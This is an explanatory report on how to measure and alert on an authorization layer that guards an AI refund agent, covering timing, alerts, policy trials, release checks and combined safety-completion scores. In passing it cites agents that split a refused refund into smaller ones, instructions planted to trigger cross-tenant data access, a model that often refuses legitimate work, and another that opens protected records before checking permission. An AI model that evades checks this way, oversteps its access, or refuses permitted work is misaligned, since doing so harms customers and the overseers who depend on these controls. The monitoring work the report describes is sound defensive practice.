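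The metrics also arrive in one-minute batches, according to AWS's *AgentCore provided gateway metrics and logs*. Averaging each minute's p99 over a month doesn't give the month's p99, because a minute with ten calls would count as much as one with a thousand.

Both of those pages date from the service's preview, but a later guide from the monitoring company Splunk gives the same three definitions. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore generated observability data* shows that the policy component now produces its own metrics and spans. A span that covers only the policy check would remove the need for subtraction. AWS describes the ready-made dashboard as having one chart for average latency and separate charts for allowed and denied decisions, so an operator can't use these charts to see whether denied calls were quicker.

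Some gateways report their own time. Affinidi's *Metrics reference* lists a field for the time its gateway spends before it forwards a request. This figure combines authentication, policy evaluation and any extensions, but excludes the time the tool takes. Affinidi also gives calls rejected before forwarding a different status from calls that fail afterwards, so denials are easy to exclude from the tool's timings.

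### Client and server time in MCP

For tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), OpenTelemetry's *package mcpconv* defines two durations. The client duration runs from sending a request until the response arrives, and the server duration runs from receiving the request until the server sends the result. Each machine measures its duration with its own clock, so the clocks don't need to be synchronized.

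The difference between the two is often called network time, but it may include authorization, depending on where the layer runs:

| Where the layer runs | Included in client duration? | Included in server duration? | Client minus server |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the agent's software, before it sends the call | No | No | Network and queues |
| At a gateway between the agent and the tool server | Yes | No | Network, queues and authorization |
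| Inside the tool server | Yes | Yes | Network and queues |

In the first case, neither duration includes authorization, so the authorization layer needs its own timer. In the third, the server duration includes both the policy check and the payment company's work, so the tool server has to time its request to the payment company separately.

A gateway offers a neater solution, because it acts as a server to the agent and as a client to the tool. If it records both durations, its own time is:

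gateway time = gateway's server duration − gateway's client duration

This removes network time on both sides. The remaining time still includes authentication and format conversion, as well as the wait for the manager's approval if the gateway keeps the request open during it. If the gateway retries a call, the operator has to subtract the time for every attempt and the pauses between them.

The subtraction should again happen for each call. OpenTelemetry defines the two durations as histograms, which count the calls in each range of times and don't keep the individual values. An operator therefore needs spans with a shared trace identifier to match the two sides of one refund. The error attribute on these durations is optional, so failed calls may be mixed in with successful ones unless the team adds the attribute.

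The most reliable method is to have the layer log its own timestamps immediately before and after each decision. The number of calls the timer covers also matters. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) timed the controls in a product that writes quarterly reports. The typical check for data leaks took 3.68 ms and the typical write to the audit log took 6.34 ms. Added up over a whole run, these came to well under 0.2% of the total time. The timer on the access check recorded no measurements, because tool calls inside the fixed procedure didn't pass through that check. A dashboard that shows missing values as zero would have made the access check look like the fastest part of the system.

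## Which numbers should trigger an alert or hold back a release?

An operator who kept every measure described so far would have several dozen figures for one refund agent, and nobody can act on all of them. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, an introduction to running large software services, sorts monitoring output by how soon a person has to act. An alert needs action immediately, a ticket can wait a few days, and nobody reads a log until something else goes wrong. The refund agent's measures sort in a similar way:

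| Use | Examples (invented month) | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate every case | Refunds that bypassed the layer (4), successful crossings to another shop's data (2), refunds that ran after a refusal (0) | Alert |
| Compare with a baseline | Denials by reason, unknown rate (0.31%), duplicates per thousand writes (0.37) | Ticket, or an alert if the jump is large |
| Set an age limit | Open outcomes (20, the oldest 26 days), approval requests nobody has answered | Ticket before the limit |
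| Describe only | Total denial rate (4%), approval rate (96.6%), harmless resends (1,157) | None |

The events in the first row need no baseline, because the right number is zero and a single case means a control has failed. The alert rule still has to be narrow. A rule that fired on every refund with no decision on file would mostly have caught refunds that staff issued by hand, which can go on a daily list instead.

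Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* explains that when alerts come too often, people skim or ignore them, including the real ones. Google's Bigtable database team once got so many alerts that it often missed the problems that affected users. The team temporarily relaxed its performance target and switched off email alerts, which gave the engineers time to fix the underlying faults.

Google also recommends alerting mainly on problems that users can see. That works less well for an authorization layer, because a customer who is refunded $120 for a $60 lamp may never complain.

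### Baselines and age limits

*Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024), the current guide from the US standards agency NIST, suggests establishing the average for a rate first and then an acceptable range around it. The range matters most for small counts. The 50 refused cross-tenant attempts come to about 1.7 a day. If they arrived independently, an alert set at five refusals in one day would fire by chance about once every five weeks, and an alert set at seven about once every 20 months.

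Splitting the figures too finely brings the false alarms back. With 100 shops and six denial reasons, the operator would have 600 daily counts. If each count triggered an alert when it was more than two standard deviations from its average, there would be about 27 alerts on an ordinary day. It seems better to alert on the total for each denial reason and use the shop figures to find the cause.

A baseline can also include a fault. If the session mix-up behind 14 of the 50 refusals had been there for months, 50 would look normal. The operator should examine the cases in the baseline month before treating its average as acceptable.

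Age limits for alerts should be based on how long someone has to act. If the payment company keeps idempotency keys for 24 hours, a ticket opened at 12 hours leaves time to resend the payment safely, but 24 hours is too late. A reminder about an approval request that expires after ten minutes has to go out before it expires.

### Why a safety figure needs a completion figure

A layer that refuses everything has a perfect record on harm. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, found a less obvious version of this problem. They wrote 50 scenarios in which the operation stayed the same and only the evidence of permission changed, for example a refund before and after somebody revoked the authority to issue it. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, then reviewed 80 lawful and 80 forbidden requests with the same instructions but two output settings:

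| Output setting | Forbidden requests that ran | Lawful requests that ran |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model asked to follow a format | 0 of 80 | 10 of 80 |
| Software enforced the format | 0 of 80 | 71 of 80 |

An operator who counted only harm would see no difference between the settings. But with the first setting, the model correctly refused only 22 of the 80 forbidden requests. The other 58 failed only because the software couldn't read the model's answer. So the report should also include the share of reviews that produce a usable decision.

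Adding a second reviewer shows the same need for both figures. In another test by Jing and colleagues, with 448 forbidden and 767 lawful requests, a call went ahead only if every reviewer allowed it:

| Reviewers | Forbidden requests approved | Lawful requests approved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-9B alone | 261 | 656 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 648 |
| Qwen3.5-27B alone | 1 | 757 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, then Safeguard | 0 | 586 |

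The first addition removed 260 wrong approvals and eight lawful ones, which is an excellent tradeoff. The second removed one wrong approval and 171 lawful ones. The second addition might be worthwhile for deleting databases, but hardly for $60 refunds.

Most of the safety measures for the refund agent have a natural partner:

| Safety figure | Completion figure |
|---|---|
| False allows | False denials |
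| Planted requests that managers refuse | Legitimate requests that they approve |
| Duplicate refunds | Refunds left with an unknown outcome |
| Test searches that return another shop's data | Searches that find the shop's own data |

### How a team can meet a target and make things worse

Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues that common targets for security teams can do harm. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC*, he warns that analysts judged on how fast they close tickets have a reason to dismiss alerts as false alarms without investigating. Targets for an authorization layer can have the same effect:

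| Target | Easy way to meet it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Denial rate of at most 3% | Allow the 1,000 refunds that no policy matched | About 700 refunds that deserved refusal go out |
| Typical approval within ten seconds | Approve without reading | Managers catch fewer bad requests |
| No outcome unknown for more than a week | Mark the seven oldest cases "not done" and pay again | Perhaps six customers get paid twice |

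The 700 comes from the invented review of denials, where 30% of such refusals were false. The six is based on the assumption that the old cases resemble the settled ones, and 240 of the 280 settled cases had gone out. The dashboard improves in all three rows.

A target for more denials is no better. If managers praise the security team for "threats blocked", the team has less reason to fix the tool description that causes 1,800 malformed calls, because those calls make up nearly half of the threats it is credited with blocking.

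According to Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead*, Chismon would report only how quickly a team detects and responds to attacks, and keep ticket counts for the manager's own use. Real attacks should be rare, so he recommends staging some. The refund operator could do this by sending a refund that bypasses the layer in a test shop and timing the response. But Chismon's rule is for teams whose whole job is detection. An authorization layer also has to let legitimate work through, and response time doesn't measure whether it wrongly refuses customers' refunds.

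### Trying a policy without enforcing it

A team can test a new rule on live traffic before letting it block anything. According to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, Amazon's agent gateway checks each request against both the active policies and the trial policy, but only the active ones affect the decision. LOG_ONLY can be applied to a single policy, which leaves the others in force, or to the whole policy engine, which stops every policy from blocking anything. A live product that needs protection during the trial should use the single-policy setting.

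AWS provides three counts for trial policies:

- **Matches** are requests to which the policy applied.
- **Decision flips** are requests on which it would have changed the decision.
- **Incomplete evaluations** are requests for which the trial check was only partial, so matches and flips may be missing.

Suppose the shops want to forbid refunds on items they have already replaced. A month's trial might produce these figures:

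| Invented trial | Refunds |
|---|---:|
| Proposed | 100,000 |
| Evaluation incomplete | 1,000 |
| Evaluation complete | 99,000 |
| – rule matched | 700 |
| – – already refused under another rule | 200 |
| – – decision would have flipped | 500 |

Somebody has to read the 500 flips to tell whether they are good or bad. If reviewers checked 100 and found that 90 deserved refusal, enforcing the rule would stop about 450 bad refunds a month and wrongly refuse about 50 customers. Before enforcing the rule, the operator might fix it so that it recognises a second lamp in the same order.

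AWS treats the number of flips as the key signal for deciding whether to enforce a policy, and says that a sustained zero means the policy won't block current traffic. But a policy with no flips may still be useless. If it refers to a misspelled field, it will match nothing and have no flips. If it has many matches but no flips, the existing rules already refuse those calls, so it could serve as a backup but adds no protection today.

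The trial may also have been too short to include the calls that the rule is meant to stop. In the invented month, planted instructions caused only three cross-tenant attempts. Even if the three had arrived independently, a one-week trial would have had about a 45% chance of missing them all. Sending forbidden test calls during the trial is a better check, because each should produce a match.

Incomplete evaluations make a count of zero flips even weaker evidence. In the invented trial they are 1% of requests, but they could include a much larger share of the flips if long or unusual requests are the ones that fail. AWS suggests an alarm if incomplete evaluations continue at a steady rate.

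Two trial policies can also interact, but AWS tests each one only against the active policies. Suppose one new rule permits gift-card refunds and another forbids them above $100. A $150 gift-card refund counts as a flip for the first rule, because that rule alone would turn a refusal into a permission. With both rules active, the refund would still be refused. A trial also doesn't show how the agent reacts to new refusals, because the agent never receives them. Retries and workarounds would begin only after enforcement. If they cause trouble, AWS lets the operator switch the policy back to trial mode without deleting it.

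If a guardrail gives each request a risk score, the trial can also help set the threshold. AWS recommends collecting days or weeks of scores and comparing them with labelled examples. Without labels, it suggests reading samples from 0 to 0.2, 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.8 to 1.0. It makes sense to also sample scores just above 0.7, AWS's example threshold, because those ranges skip them and a small change in the threshold would decide whether those requests get through.

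### What should hold back a release

Jing and colleagues propose three separate checks before a change to a guardrail goes live. The changed guardrail must block a chosen set of forbidden effects, return usable decisions, and still allow every lawful request on a list the team fixed in advance. Improvements elsewhere can't make up for failing to allow a request on that list.

Their reason is that totals can hide losses. When they replaced a simple review format with the enforced one, Qwen3.5-9B completed 13 lawful requests that it hadn't completed before, but no longer completed two others, a delegated refund and a handover between clinicians. The total rose by 11, but anyone who depended on those two requests would have been worse off.

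One test run isn't enough either, because another run can reverse the result. When they repeated this comparison with different random settings, the new format raised forbidden effects from three to six in one run and cut them from 14 to three in another.

A new model should go through the same release checks as a new policy. When Yang and colleagues tried a stronger model in Claude Code's check, it blocked most of the permitted actions, but a release check that counted only misses would have approved it.

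AWS's *Strategic performance planning and measurement* recommends putting such limits into the automated process that builds and releases an agent, and revisiting them regularly. It also recommends setting a time budget for each stage of a call, so that an alarm can fire when one stage slows down, before the whole call is late.

### Understanding the plan or counting the effects

Cloud Security Alliance's *Rethinking Authorization for the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) would instead put *mean time to understand* first. This is the time a system needs to work out an agent's intent, plan, tools and data flows well enough to make a safe decision. The target is a p95 of 300 ms or less, despite the word "mean" in the name. Other proposed indicators include the time to rewrite unsafe parts of a plan and the share of revocations that take effect within five seconds.

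The best argument for this approach is that harmless steps can add up to a harmful result, as when an agent splits a refused refund into two smaller ones. In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar problem with protected records split between several agents. When the software checked each piece separately, 413 of 480 forbidden actions went ahead. When it checked the pieces together, none did, and it still supplied 459 of 480 required, authorized actions, the same number as before. Counting bad effects would have revealed the problem only after the records had gone out.

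But that improvement came from checking the right information, not checking faster. A system could misread every plan and still meet the target by finishing in 200 ms. The formula also adds the p95s of the separate stages, which can give the wrong total. And because it includes human review, an operator could get under 300 ms by asking managers less often.

Counts of decisions and effects arrive late, but the operator can check them against the payment company's records, and a wrong refund costs money whether or not anyone understood the plan. Schroeder and colleagues advise leaving out any figure that neither directly shows how a control performs nor tracks a material risk. The count of unauthorized refunds clearly meets this standard. Time to understand would meet it if operators showed that slow understanding tends to come before bad effects, but the Cloud Security Alliance article has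 no such data.

It therefore seems best to put effects first and record the time to understand as a descriptive figure. An operator can also measure understanding by planting harmful multi-step plans and counting how many the layer detects, since speed alone can't improve that count.

Official guidance doesn't settle the dispute. In a report on monitoring AI systems after release, NIST (2026) notes repeated calls for more guidance on methods. In a separate outline, NIST (2026) plans a volume of security controls for agents, part of a series due to be final in 2027. Until then, operators have to set most of their limits from their own records.

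### One score or separate figures

A single score is easy to use, but it can hide many failures in one group of tests. *SkillTester* (2026), a benchmark for add-on skills that agents can install, averages the pass rates of three groups of security tests. It labels a skill "Pass" at 100, "Caution" from 80 up to 100, and "Risky" below 80. A skill that passed every test in two groups but failed 60% of its permission tests would average 80 and get the label "Caution". The score also gives a trivial failure the same weight as a serious one.

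A better kind of single score requires safety and completion in the same case. Zhang and colleagues pair a forbidden use with an authorized one and calculate:

success = (1 − forbidden use happened) × authorized use completed

Each term is 0 or 1, so a layer that refuses everything scores zero, as does one that allows everything. The order of calculation matters. A layer that refused everything in half of the pairs and allowed everything in the other half would succeed in none of them, but averaging each term across all pairs before multiplying would give it a score of 25%.

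Even this score can hide a lot. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *DEPUTYBENCH*, gave agents 100 office tasks, each in one version where the records authorized the request and one where they didn't. An agent passed if it did no harm in either version and finished the authorized work. The two leading models were practically tied:

| Model | Passed both versions | Broke a rule in the unauthorized version | Finished the authorized version |
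|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT 6.2 Astra | 59.8% | 7.7% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 59.3% | 34.3% | 91.7% |

Astra often refused legitimate work. Neon finished most of it, but often opened protected records before checking whether it had permission. A hospital and a lamp shop would probably make different choices between the two.

The tie also depends on the mix of tasks. Of the 100 tasks, 42 restricted access to some records. Astra passed 72.2% of these and Neon passed 10.3%. Of the other 58, Astra passed 50.9% and Neon passed 94.8%. If 20 tasks had restricted records, the same pass rates would put Neon ahead by 78% to 55%. With 80 such tasks, Astra would lead by 68% to 27%.

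A joint score is therefore most useful in release tests, where the team can match the mix of tasks to its own product and run each request both with and without permission. In live use, each refund request arrives in only one of those forms, so the operator can't calculate the score and has to watch the separate figures.
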